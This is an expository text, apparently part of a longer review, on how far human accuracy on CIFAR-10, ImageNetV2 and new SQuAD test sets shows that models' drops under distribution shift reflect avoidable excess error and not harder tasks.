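People scoring above the models' trend line doesn't prove that the models got worse. That inference assumes that a harder task should affect people and equally good models alike. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one, while people score 94% and 85%. If the line predicts 80% on the shifted set for a model that scores 94% on the original, people are 5 points above the line.

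As in an earlier example, the best possible score could have fallen from 100% to 85%, which would account for the 90% model's whole drop. The hypothetical model that matches people would be 6 points below the best possible score on the original test set and 5 points below it on the shifted one, so it would have come slightly closer. People would have gone from 6 points below the best possible score to matching it. They are above the line because they came closer to the best possible score, which the human skill assumption rules out.

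The assumption is therefore still needed, and with it the line gives a neat result. The matching model falls from h to β(h), a drop of h − β(h). Under the assumption, the best possible score fell by at most h − h′. Subtracting one from the other leaves

growth in the matching model's excess error ≥ h′ − β(h)

The right-hand side is people's effective robustness. In the example, at least 5 of the matching model's 14 points are growth in excess error.

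Without the assumption, the best possible score may have fallen by as much as 1 − h′, and the guarantee shrinks to

growth in the matching model's excess error ≥ [h′ − β(h)] − (1 − h)

Without the assumption, the guaranteed growth in excess error is therefore people's distance above the line minus their error rate on the original test set. People who score 94% on that set have an error rate of 6%, so being 5 points above the line doesn't guarantee any growth. If they had scored 92% on the shifted test set, they would have been 12 points above the line, and excess error would have grown by at least 6 points.

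If people score 5 points above the line, a model on the line with the same accuracy as people on the original test set is at least 5 points below the best possible score on the shifted test set.

### Shifts without a clear line

All of this requires a line that predicts models' scores well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to find out how common such lines are. For many shifts, the fit on the probit scale was nearly perfect, and changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data only moved the model along the line. For other shifts, the fit was much weaker.

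| Original and shifted test sets | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and its new test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, earlier and later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, the models' scores formed no usable trend line. Models that scored 95% on slides from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. A person's distance from a line through such points would mean very little. But human accuracy is hardly needed here, because some models scored 95% on the new slides, so the best possible score is at least about that high. A model that scores 50% on them must have around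 45 points of excess error.

How well the trend line fits depends on the kind of shift, in ways that are hard to foresee. When Miller, Taori and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the line's R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together, it rose to 0.93. They had predicted this from a theory in which each class is a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space and a shift moves the clouds in a random direction. In this theory, classifiers stay close to a line on the probit scale if nothing in their training depended on that direction. Pretraining on other data can supply information about the direction and put a model above the line. People's everyday experience might put them above it in the same way.

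Some models score above the line that others follow. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes ImageNet also covers, without training them on any CIFAR-10 images. These models lost less accuracy on the new test set than the usual line predicts, and they fell on a separate line. Two versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, were also slightly above the usual line, though below the ImageNet models.

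This experiment helps us interpret human scores, because people haven't trained on CIFAR-10 either. Part of the usual drop seems to come from training on the original source, which helps a model more on the old test set than on the new one. We should therefore expect people and models without that training to score above the line. But the ImageNet models still lost some accuracy, so Miller, Taori and colleagues infer that the new images are also harder for current methods.

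### Curved and inverse trends

In other cases the trend is strong but not straight. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied shifts that change how common the subgroups of a dataset are. In one kind of dataset, most of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors. A model can then do well by recognising the setting, but it will fail on outdoor cats. Typical photographs made up 90% of the original test set and half of the shifted one. The scores of 500 models per dataset followed a curve, which bent more as the link between animal and setting grew stronger. Over part of the range, models that did better on the typical photographs did consistently worse on the untypical ones. A straight line fitted to such scores would give the wrong effective robustness for both models and people.

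A trend line can even slope downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reexamined the tissue slides. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each from ten random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the original hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, so earlier studies could have missed it because of the models they chose. Teney and colleagues also found inverse trends in four of five other datasets.

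Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, traced some inverse trends to mislabelled training data. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, models that did better on the original test set also did better on the shifted one. When the researchers added wrong labels and the models memorised them, the trend reversed. It stayed positive, though weaker, for models that did not memorise everything. In a simpler simulated task with wrong labels, more training data raised scores on the original test set and lowered them on the shifted one.

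Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading clues, and showed that the straight, rising trend line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined had such a line, so they concluded that these benchmarks were poorly suited to testing for that reliance. A straight, rising line may therefore mean that the clues models rely on still work on the shifted test set.

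It may also be an average over very different groups of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the original test set had lower accuracy. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the shifted test set. A subset chosen because models fail on it could contain ambiguous images, but MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the researchers separated out examples that were merely difficult to classify. Testing people on these subsets would be a good check, because if people do well there, the best possible score is high and the models' failures are excess error.

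*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes another check, which needs no labels. It measures how often two models give the same answer on each test set. When models' accuracies on the two test sets fall close to a line on the probit scale, their rates of agreement fall close to a line with almost the same slope and intercept. When the trend in accuracy is weak, so is the trend in agreement. This is some evidence against one version of the harder-task explanation, in which annotators mislabelled many images in the new test set at random. Such errors would have lowered the models' accuracy but not their agreement with each other. The check can't rule out ambiguous images, which would lower both. Liang and colleagues also found that predictions of accuracy based on agreement were systematically too high when models used misleading clues.

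### People who score above every model

People often score higher on the original test set than any of the models that went into the line, so the prediction for them is an extrapolation. How much this matters depends on the scale. Suppose people score 95% on the original ImageNet test set, 12 points above the best model of 2019. These are the predictions for ImageNetV2 from Recht and colleagues' published line and from three others drawn through pairs of models in their table:

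| Line | Predicted score on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Published straight line | 85% |
| Straight line through two of the stronger models | 86–87% |
| Probit line through the strongest and weakest models | 90% |
| Logit line through the same two models | 91% |

If people scored 91% on the new images, they would be 6 points above the published line but on the logit line. We can't tell which line is right from how well each fits the models' scores. Mania and Sra found that two straight segments, one for the weakest few models and one for the rest, fitted the ImageNet scores almost exactly as well as a single probit line (R² of 0.997 against 0.998). The two fits agree over the models' range of accuracy and diverge only beyond it, where people score.

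Extrapolation can also miss a sudden change in the trend. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that the network ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among stronger models each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A line fitted only to the weaker models would have predicted near-chance accuracy for people and for better models, so both would have seemed extraordinarily robust.

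The safest comparison uses models that match people's accuracy on the original test set, because it needs no extrapolation. If no model does, people's distance above the line is convincing only if it is large on every scale on which a line fits the models well. The previous section's direct comparison between people and a single model avoids this problem because it doesn't use the line.

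## People and models on reading comprehension from new sources

The SQuAD study by Miller and colleagues allows a comparison without extrapolation, because people and the best model, XLNet, both scored 95.1 on the original test set. On questions about Amazon product reviews, people scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. Miller and colleagues concluded that a change in the Bayes error could not explain the models' whole drop on any of their three test sets from new sources. The scores prove this for two of the sets, but for the third, with questions about New York Times articles, the conclusion depends on the human skill assumption.

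### Four test sets from one procedure

Each SQuAD question comes with a short passage, and the answer is a word or phrase from that passage. In one passage from the New York Times set, a man recalls that his family could nearly have formed a baseball team, while another family could have formed a whole football team. The question is which sport his own family could fill a team for, and the correct answer is "baseball". F1, the word-overlap score introduced earlier, gives only partial credit to a longer answer such as "full baseball team".

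Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's procedure on four kinds of text. For the new Wikipedia set, they drew 48 articles from the list of 10,000 used for SQuAD, in versions from around June 2016, and avoided any article already in the public parts of SQuAD. The other three sets use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In each case, the researchers matched passage length to SQuAD's. Crowd workers wrote and answered up to five questions per passage, and at least two other workers then answered each question. Each finished set had about 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

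Benchmarks from different teams differ in their instructions, workers and question style as well as their text. The new test sets were meant to change only the source of the text. The researchers ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on these sets, with the same settings as in the original submissions.

Three of the researchers served as the human baseline because they doubted that crowd workers' answers were a good enough standard. The workers didn't know how much detail SQuAD answers usually include and got no feedback on their answers. After the practice questions described earlier, the three researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each new test set and from SQuAD's development set, which is public and comes from the same source as the hidden test set. They averaged 95.1, well above SQuAD's official human score of about 91.

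The models' original scores come from the hidden test set, so people and models did not answer quite the same original questions. This probably matters little, because the models' scores on the development set and the hidden test set matched closely, except for three models trained on the development set.

### Where people and models ended up

The table gives F1 scores for people and for three models that nearly matched them on SQuAD, along with the drops for people and for the average model.

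| Test set | People | XLNet | XLNet-123 | SpanBERT | Human drop | Average model drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 95.1 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 94.6 | | |
| New Wikipedia | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| New York Times | 95.0 | 84.4 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Reddit | 92.2 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 85.4 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Amazon | 92.1 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 3.0 | 17.4 |

The models' scores on each new test set rose roughly linearly with their SQuAD scores, with R² ranging from 0.99 on the new Wikipedia set to 0.89 on Amazon. Each additional point on SQuAD corresponded to 1.02 points on the New York Times set, 1.19 on Reddit and 1.36 on Amazon. Stronger models therefore lost fewer points on Amazon. A standard version of BERT lost 11.9, while the older AllenNLP BiDAF lost 21.0. On the probit scale, the Amazon line fitted better (R² of 0.94) and had a slope of 0.95, so strong and weak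 models lost nearly the same amount.

XLNet did unusually badly on the New York Times set, losing 10.7 points where the closely related XLNet-123 lost 2.2. XLNet's rate of exactly correct answers fell by about 40 points. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual punctuation characters, but the drop persisted after they standardised them. XLNet therefore makes the difference between people and models look larger than it typically was. Compared with XLNet-123 and SpanBERT, people were 6 to 7 points ahead on Reddit and Amazon and 2 to 3 points ahead on the New York Times set.

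### How far the best possible score could have fallen

People scored 92.1 on the Amazon set, so the best possible score can have fallen by at most 7.9 points, even if it was 100 on SQuAD. The average model lost 17.4 points, so at least 9.5 of them were growth in excess error. Under the human skill assumption, the best possible score fell by no more than people's 3.0 points, and the guaranteed growth rises to 14.4. The same calculation for all three new sources gives these figures for the average model:

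| Test set | Largest possible fall in the best possible score | Guaranteed growth in excess error | Guaranteed growth with the human skill assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 5.0 | none | 3.7 |
| Reddit | 7.8 | 6.2 | 11.1 |
| Amazon | 7.9 | 9.5 | 14.4 |

On the New York Times set, a harder task could explain the average model's whole drop. The best possible score could have fallen 3.8 points, from 100 to 96.2. People would then have been 4.9 points below it on SQuAD and only 1.2 points below it on the newspaper questions. That difference is plausible, since journalists write for general readers and many Wikipedia articles are technical. People also scored well above the trend line on this set, but, as discussed in the previous section, that isn't enough to rule out this explanation without the assumption.

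However, 100 is a generous estimate of the best possible score on SQuAD. If wrong or ambiguous reference answers kept that score below 98.8, it can't have fallen by 3.8 points, and the average model must have got worse. One participant scored 96.3 on the New York Times set. The best possible score there is at least that high, so it can have fallen by at most 3.7 points, just less than the average model's drop of 3.8. But 96.3 was the highest of three scores, each uncertain by about a point, so a margin of 0.1 is too small to show that the average model got worse.

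The results for Reddit and Amazon are much safer. Each participant's scores on these sets are uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. Lowering the human averages by that much still leaves guaranteed growth of 4.7 points for Reddit and 8.0 points for Amazon without the assumption.

These figures are averages across models, including many weak ones with large drops. The standard version of BERT lost 11.5 points on Reddit and 11.9 on Amazon, so without the assumption, its excess error is guaranteed to have grown by only 3.7 and 4.0 points. XLNet-123++, another variant of XLNet, lost 7.7 points on Amazon, slightly less than the 7.9 points by which the best possible score could have fallen, so the assumption is needed even there to show that its excess error grew. By contrast, XLNet itself lost so much on the New York Times set that, even without the assumption, at least 5.7 points of its drop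 were growth in excess error.

### People also lost points on new Wikipedia questions

The new Wikipedia set used the same source as SQuAD, yet people lost an average of 2.7 points on it, with all three participants losing between 2.4 and 3.2. XLNet also lost 2.7 points, and the average model lost 1.5. People lost slightly more than most models did, so the comparison gives no sign that the models got worse.

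Humans probably scored lower partly because the new questions and answers were slightly less reliable. Miller and colleagues had to hire workers through a different platform, and each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. The researchers inspected 1,894 new Wikipedia questions on which the workers had not all agreed. They removed 85 and deleted faulty reference answers from another 444. The models scored 0.86 points higher on average on the cleaned set, which is more than half of their drop.

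The choice of articles may also have affected the results. The new Wikipedia questions come from only 48 articles, compared with 797 for the New York Times set and over 1,900 each for Reddit and Amazon. A few difficult articles could lower both human and model scores, and the published margins of error don't seem to allow for this, because they are calculated as if the questions were independent.

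If the new answers lowered human scores by 2 or 3 points on every set, then most of the human drop on Reddit and Amazon did not come from the change of source. The new Wikipedia set is a fairer baseline for testing the effect of source, since the same procedure produced its questions and answers as those for Reddit and Amazon. Compared with that set, people lost only 0.2 points on Reddit and 0.3 on Amazon, while the average model lost about 12.5 and 15.9. If the human skill assumption holds for these pairs, excess error grew by at least 12.3 and 15.6 points, slightly more than in the comparison with SQuAD.

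People scored 2.6 points higher on the New York Times set than on the new Wikipedia set, while the average model scored about 2.3 points lower. Under the assumption, the guaranteed growth is then 4.9 points instead of 3.7. But the rise in human scores makes the assumption more doubtful here. People may have scored higher because the newspaper questions were less ambiguous, which is consistent with the assumption. Or they may be better at reading newspapers than encyclopedias, which would violate it.

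Faulty answers can't explain much of the drop on Amazon. When the researchers cleaned that set in the same way, the models' average score changed by less than 0.1 points. Agreement between models supports this. *Agreement-on-the-Line* found that rates of agreement among 99 of the study's models on SQuAD and Amazon also lay close to a straight line (R² of 0.94). *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) used such agreement to predict the scores of small language models trained on SQuAD. With suitably varied models, its predictions were off by about 6% on Amazon and 3% on Reddit. As the previous section explained, such predictions would not work if random errors in the answer key had caused most of the drop.

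### Other measures of difficulty

Miller and colleagues also tested whether the new sets contained more of the questions that models already found hard. They sorted the answers into types, such as people, places and numbers, and measured each model's score on every type in SQuAD. They then predicted its score on a new set from how common each type was there. For example, suppose a model scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places in SQuAD. If half of SQuAD's answers are of each type, the model scores 87.5 overall. If the new set has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, its predicted score there is 82.5.

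On Reddit, this method predicted a drop of 2 to 3 points, but the actual drop was 14.0. The group repeated it with a measure of how much the question and the answer sentence differ in structure, and it predicted a drop of 1.9 points. Differences in passage length didn't explain the drops either.

The researchers sorted 192 questions from each set by hand according to the kind of reasoning required. About 8% of the SQuAD questions required world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage, compared with 20% on Reddit and 19% on Amazon. Questions that required combining several sentences made up 9% of the SQuAD sample and 17% of both the New York Times and Amazon samples. But reweighting the scores by these categories predicted almost no drop.

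These predictions assume that a model does equally well on a given type of question wherever the text comes from. They failed, so the models did worse within each category, but that could also happen if the questions in every category were more ambiguous. The hand-sorted sample is some evidence against this. The researchers judged 1.6% of the questions ambiguous on SQuAD, the New York Times set and the Reddit set, and 1.0% on Amazon. These are only two or three questions per sample, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed. But to lower the best possible score by 14 points, ambiguity would have to affect at least 14% of the questions, or about 27 in a sample of 192. The new Wikipedia set had the most ambiguous questions, at 3.6%, which fits the human drop there, though that is only seven questions.

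Ambiguous questions may explain part of the models' drops, which were smaller on questions that all the crowd workers answered the same way. But workers may also disagree on clear questions that require careful reading. The human scores limit how much ambiguity could have contributed to the drops, but they can't show whether workers disagreed on a particular question because it was ambiguous or because it required careful reading.

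### Training on more than SQuAD

If the models' extra errors are avoidable, a different way of training should reduce them. Miller and colleagues tested five models from a 2019 competition whose entrants had trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best of them, Delphi, scored 94.7 on SQuAD, slightly less than XLNet, but it scored 93.4 on the New York Times set, 88.0 on Reddit and 87.7 on Amazon. It beat every model trained only on SQuAD on the three new sets, and its Reddit and Amazon scores were well above the trend line.

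Delphi scored about 87.7 on Amazon, so even without human scores it is clear that at least 6 points of XLNet's error there, at a score of 81.7, were avoidable. More data didn't always help. Several of the other competition models stayed close to the ordinary trend line, and all five scored below people on the three new sources. Delphi was about 4 points behind people on both Reddit and Amazon.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including all four of these test sets. Nearly all scored lower on average outside SQuAD. Models fully trained on SQuAD followed the same trend whatever their design or size, and two training methods intended to improve robustness made no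 noticeable difference. The new Wikipedia set was again an exception, with scores close to those on SQuAD.

Language models that had seen no SQuAD examples, or only a few in their prompts, were well above the trend line. The best model given examples in its prompt scored about as high on the other 15 datasets as the best fully trained model but more than 10 points lower on SQuAD, so its drop was smaller mainly because it started lower. Awadalla and colleagues also trained models on small samples of SQuAD and found that effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

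As on CIFAR-10, part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original source. A specialised model comes closer to the best possible score on the original test set, so its excess error grows more when the source changes, even if it handles the new source as well as a general model does. Because this growth measures how unevenly a model performs across sources, the model's distance below the human score on Amazon reviews is more useful for judging how well it reads them.

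### Where models stand now

Newer language models also follow the trend lines. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* found that language models trained on SQuAD fell on a shared line even if they had been pretrained on different text. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) found that pretraining on more text did not improve robustness on average for this kind of question answering.

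These later studies examined how models' scores relate to each other and did not test people again, so the human scores from 2020 are still the benchmark. Awadalla and colleagues treated the human score of about 95 on SQuAD as a ceiling, but it is only a lower bound on the best possible score. In the original study, Delphi's results were the closest to human performance on Reddit and Amazon. Much stronger models now exist and may well have passed people on all four sets, but without their scores on these questions we cannot know whether they have, or by how much.

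A current model that gives a correct answer in a full sentence would get a low F1, because the reference answers are short phrases. But in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, Sengupta, Yin and colleagues found that language models struggled to pick out long answers in specialised fields such as medicine and law. People had 500 practice questions to learn SQuAD's answer conventions, so a fair test would give a model similar guidance.

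The test sets have also been public since 2020, so a model may have seen the answers in training. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested four fairly small language models on SQuAD questions without the passages. The models answered only 2% to 6% correctly, which suggests they remembered few answers, but larger models may remember more.

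If a model that had not seen the answers scored above 92 on Amazon, that would strengthen the evidence that the 2020 models' drop came from weaknesses in the models, because a harder task could explain even less of it.

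## People and models on a second ImageNet test set

The first test of people on a replicated image benchmark used CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues looked through the new images that most models had got wrong and judged all of them valid and recognisable. Because they had picked those images themselves, they also asked the nine graduate students mentioned earlier to label the hardest old and new images in random order. The students averaged 77% on the 500 old images and 78% on the 115 new ones. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 5. Recht and colleagues took this to suggest that the new images were harder only for trained models, and called for larger tests of people on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

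All nine students labelled the same 115 new images, so averaging their scores removes little of the sampling error, and a real drop of several points in human accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The best model scored 95.5% on the whole new test set, so the best possible score can have fallen by at most 4.5 points. A standard network fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, and at least 3.6 of those 8.1 points must therefore come from growth in its excess error. The best model's drop of 2.9 points could still be due to a harder task.

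*Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* describes a much larger experiment. Its six authors include all four creators of ImageNetV2. Five of the six spent weeks learning ImageNet's thousand classes and then labelled 2,000 photographs, half of them from ImageNetV2.

### More than one right answer

ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, and the usual score, top-1 accuracy, is the share of photographs for which a model's first choice matches that label. A single label works badly when a photograph shows several things. One picture has a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground, but its official label is "picket fence", for the fence behind them. Classes can also overlap. An African elephant with tusks, for example, also belongs to the class "tusker". Some photographs don't contain enough information to settle the label, such as one of a stretch of water that could be a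 lake or the sea.

In the original ImageNet test set, 18.2% of the photographs the researchers reviewed had more than one correct label, with an average of 2.3 labels each. A person who recognised everything in every photograph but had to guess which correct label was the official one would be wrong on a little over half of these photographs and score about 90% overall. Because the best possible score could be as low as 90%, a harder task could lower it by up to 10 points, nearly enough to explain the best models' 11-point drop on ImageNetV2. Top-1 accuracy could therefore hardly have ruled out a harder task, even if the people tested had recognised everything.

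Models may also be better than people at guessing the official label, because they have trained on a million labels chosen in the same way. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the original test set and found that recent models had improved much less on these than on the official ones. This suggests that part of the models' progress came from learning the quirks of the original labelling.

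Another common score, top-5 accuracy, counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right. That is too generous for similar classes. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model that only recognises a turtle can list all five and be marked correct.

The researchers instead used multi-label accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any label judged valid for the photograph. To find the valid labels, they collected the top predictions of 72 models on 40,683 photographs, about half of them from ImageNetV2. This produced 182,597 unique photograph-label pairs, and three of the researchers spent three months marking each pair correct or incorrect. The typical model scored 8.9 points higher on multi-label accuracy than on top-1 accuracy, but the ranking of the models changed little.

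Reviewing every prediction matters because an answer key made for old models can mark a new model's valid answers wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined 676 apparent mistakes that a later model made on the original photographs and found that nearly half were not clear mistakes. In a sample of 100 apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, 47 were cases where the model was right or the official label was wrong. If a similar share of the mistakes counted in the 2020 study had been valid answers, the study would have exaggerated the models' drop, because the models made more apparent mistakes on the new photographs.

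The experts also flagged drawings, heavily edited pictures, and photographs whose official label was wrong or unclear. The dataset's page at TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, recommends excluding these from the score and counting an answer as correct if the experts could not agree on it. The percentages in the 2020 paper imply that about 980 of the 1,000 test photographs from each set were scored. The human scores therefore apply to cleaned test sets, on which the best possible score should be close to 100%.

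Cleaning and multi-label scoring also made the drop smaller. Models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 under the official labels, but 5 to 8 in this study. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes a substantial part of the original drop to photographs with several valid labels. The human scores can help explain the remaining 5 to 8 points.

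### Five trained labelers

Labelling ImageNet images takes practice because people must choose among a thousand classes. They confuse similar species and forget that some classes exist. The best-known earlier human score on ImageNet, from 2015, came from one person who had practised on 500 images and could look at 13 examples of each class while working.

The five labelers in the 2020 study, whom the paper calls Humans A to E, prepared more thoroughly. They practised on original ImageNet photographs that were not part of the test, with immediate feedback and special exercises on groups such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays. They discussed classes that were hard to tell apart and wrote a 400-page guide with detailed entries for 431 classes. A dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped them with breeds. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 training images per class,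 and search for class names or browse them as a tree.

Each person labelled all 2,000 photographs in shuffled order over 28 days. The median time per photograph was 26 seconds. At that pace, all 2,000 would take about 14 hours, but the median labeller spent 36 hours because a few photographs took up to 40 minutes.

Humans A, B and C had reviewed these photographs before and took the six-month break described earlier, while D and E had never seen them. Because the images were shuffled, D and E could not easily favour one test set over the other, even if they hoped for a particular result.

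The five people gave some answers that no model had given, and the experts had not yet judged these. All five therefore took part in a final review, which added labels to 531 photographs and changed those of 239. They could not look up their own earlier answers, and for every photograph they judged model predictions alongside human answers. Still, the answers they judged included their own, and if they were too lenient towards human-looking mistakes, all the human scores are somewhat too high. This would have little effect on the comparison between old and new photographs, but it would weaken any conclusion based only on the absolute human score.

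### Human scores barely changed

The table shows multi-label accuracy with 95% confidence intervals. FixRes, the best model in the study, was trained on a billion Instagram images as well as ImageNet. AdvProp is another leading model of the time, and ResNet-50 is an older standard model.

| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Interval, original | Interval, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
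| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 81.8–86.4 | 73.2–78.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 91.9–95.0 | 86.5–90.6 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 94.0–96.7 | 87.9–91.8 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 90.0–93.5 | 89.6–93.2 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 93.1–96.0 | 92.6–95.6 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | 94.9–97.3 | 95.9–98.1 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 94.3–96.9 | 93.7–96.4 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 96.0–98.2 | 95.6–97.9 |

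Each person's scores on the two test sets differ by no more than a point. The fairest comparison is between Human D and FixRes, because they scored nearly the same on the original photographs and comparing them requires no extrapolated trend line. On the new photographs, Human D was 5.2 points ahead. Human A was 3.6 points behind FixRes on the original photographs and 1.5 points ahead on the new ones.

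On the original photographs, the confidence intervals for FixRes and the best people overlap. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it uses only the photographs that either the person or the model, but not both, got right. It gives a p-value of 0.037 for the difference between Human E and FixRes, so the evidence that anyone beat the best model on the original test set is modest. On ImageNetV2, the intervals for Humans B to E all lie above that of FixRes. For Human B, the closest of the four to FixRes, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0002.

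These tests compare a person with a model on one test set, but explaining the drop requires comparing how much each one's accuracy changed between the two sets. FixRes lost 5.2 points more than Human E. With about 980 photographs in each set, that difference is uncertain by roughly 2.8 points if the errors of people and models are unrelated, and by less if they tend to miss the same photographs. The gap between person and model therefore widened by at least about 2 points.

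Labeling times give one small sign that the new photographs were harder for people too. The median labeler took a minute or less on 77% of the original photographs but only 73% of the new ones, a difference that just exceeds what chance would usually produce. Perhaps people kept their accuracy up by working longer. That wouldn't affect the bounds, since the best possible score doesn't depend on how long labeling takes. Even among the photographs that people labeled quickly, the models did worse on the new ones. FixRes fell from 96.2% to 92.3%, while Human C rose from 99.1% to 99.7%.

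### The limit over all classes

Human E scored 96.5% on the new photographs, so the best possible score there is at least that high and can have fallen by at most 3.5 points. FixRes lost 5.9 points, so its excess error grew by at least 2.4 points. The same calculation gives a minimum growth of 1.8 points for AdvProp and 4.9 for ResNet-50. Under the human skill assumption, the best possible score fell by no more than the 0.7 points Human E lost, which raises the minimum for FixRes to 5.2 points.

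Sampling error makes the more cautious of these results fragile. The 2.4 points for FixRes depend on three measured scores and are uncertain by up to 2.6 points, so the true value could be zero. ResNet-50's drop is large enough that at least one point of guaranteed growth remains after allowing for this error. For the best model, the scores over all classes don't quite rule out a harder task unless we also assume that people were no closer to the best possible score on the new photographs than on the original ones.

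Choosing the best of five people can add a bias. The person with the highest score on a set of photographs is probably good at the task but also somewhat lucky, so their score tends to overstate their real accuracy. Human C did best on ImageNetV2, with 96.7%, and using that score would raise the guaranteed growth for FixRes to 2.6 points. Human E is the safer choice because we can pick them for the highest score on the original photographs and then use their score on the new ones, which played no part in the selection.

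### Near-perfect scores on objects

ImageNet has 590 classes of objects and 410 of organisms. People do much better on the object classes, which require fewer fine distinctions, so the limit on the best possible score is much tighter there. FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1% on object classes, again a drop of 5.9 points. The last two columns show what each person's score on the new photographs implies without the human skill assumption.

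| | Original objects | New objects | Largest possible fall in the best possible score | Guaranteed growth in FixRes's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 97.0 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Human B | 98.3 | 97.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Human C | 99.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Human D | 98.8 | 98.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Human E | 98.8 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Human C scored 99.8% on the new objects, so the task got little or no harder. Even if the best possible score on the original objects was 100%, it fell by at most 0.2 points, and at least 5.7 points of FixRes's 5.9-point drop were growth in excess error. The human skill assumption would add only 0.9 points to that minimum, because Human C scored 99.1% on the original objects.

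Human C made only one mistake on nearly 600 photographs, for a score of 99.8%. With so few mistakes, Human C's true error rate could be close to 1%, and the best possible score could then have fallen by about 1 point instead of 0.2. The risk that Human C was chosen because of a lucky score is smaller than it seems, because Human C also scored highest on the original objects and would have been the obvious choice before anyone saw the new results.

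The model's 5.9-point drop is the less certain part of the calculation, because with this many photographs it could be off by about 3 points either way. After allowing for that and for the uncertainty in Human C's score, the guaranteed growth is still at least about 2 points. ResNet-50 lost 9.7 points on objects, so its guaranteed growth is larger, at 9.5 points before allowing for sampling error and more than 4 after.

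Human C had helped write the original multi-label key, which could have made it easier to agree with. Human D had not worked on the key and had never seen the photographs. Human D still scored 98.4% on the new objects, so their accuracy can have fallen by at most 1.6 points, and the gap between Human D and FixRes must have grown by at least 4.3 points, or about 1 after allowing for sampling error. Lenient reviewing could undo this result only if it had raised Human D's score on the new objects by more than 4 points, from a true figure below about 94%, when only 1.6% of the answers were marked wrong.

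Human E's accuracy on objects fell by 1.8 points, a larger drop than anyone had over all classes. The drop amounts to only about ten photographs, but it shows why the claim that people's accuracy stayed within a point should not be applied to every subset. The argument for objects relies on people's high scores on the new photographs and does not require their scores to be equal.

### Dogs

Dog breeds make up 118 of the thousand classes and account for many of the human errors. Leaving them out raised the five people's scores by an average of 2.0 points on the original photographs and 1.8 on the new ones, while FixRes gained only 0.5 on each. As a check, the researchers removed 118 classes at random a thousand times, and the scores never changed as much.

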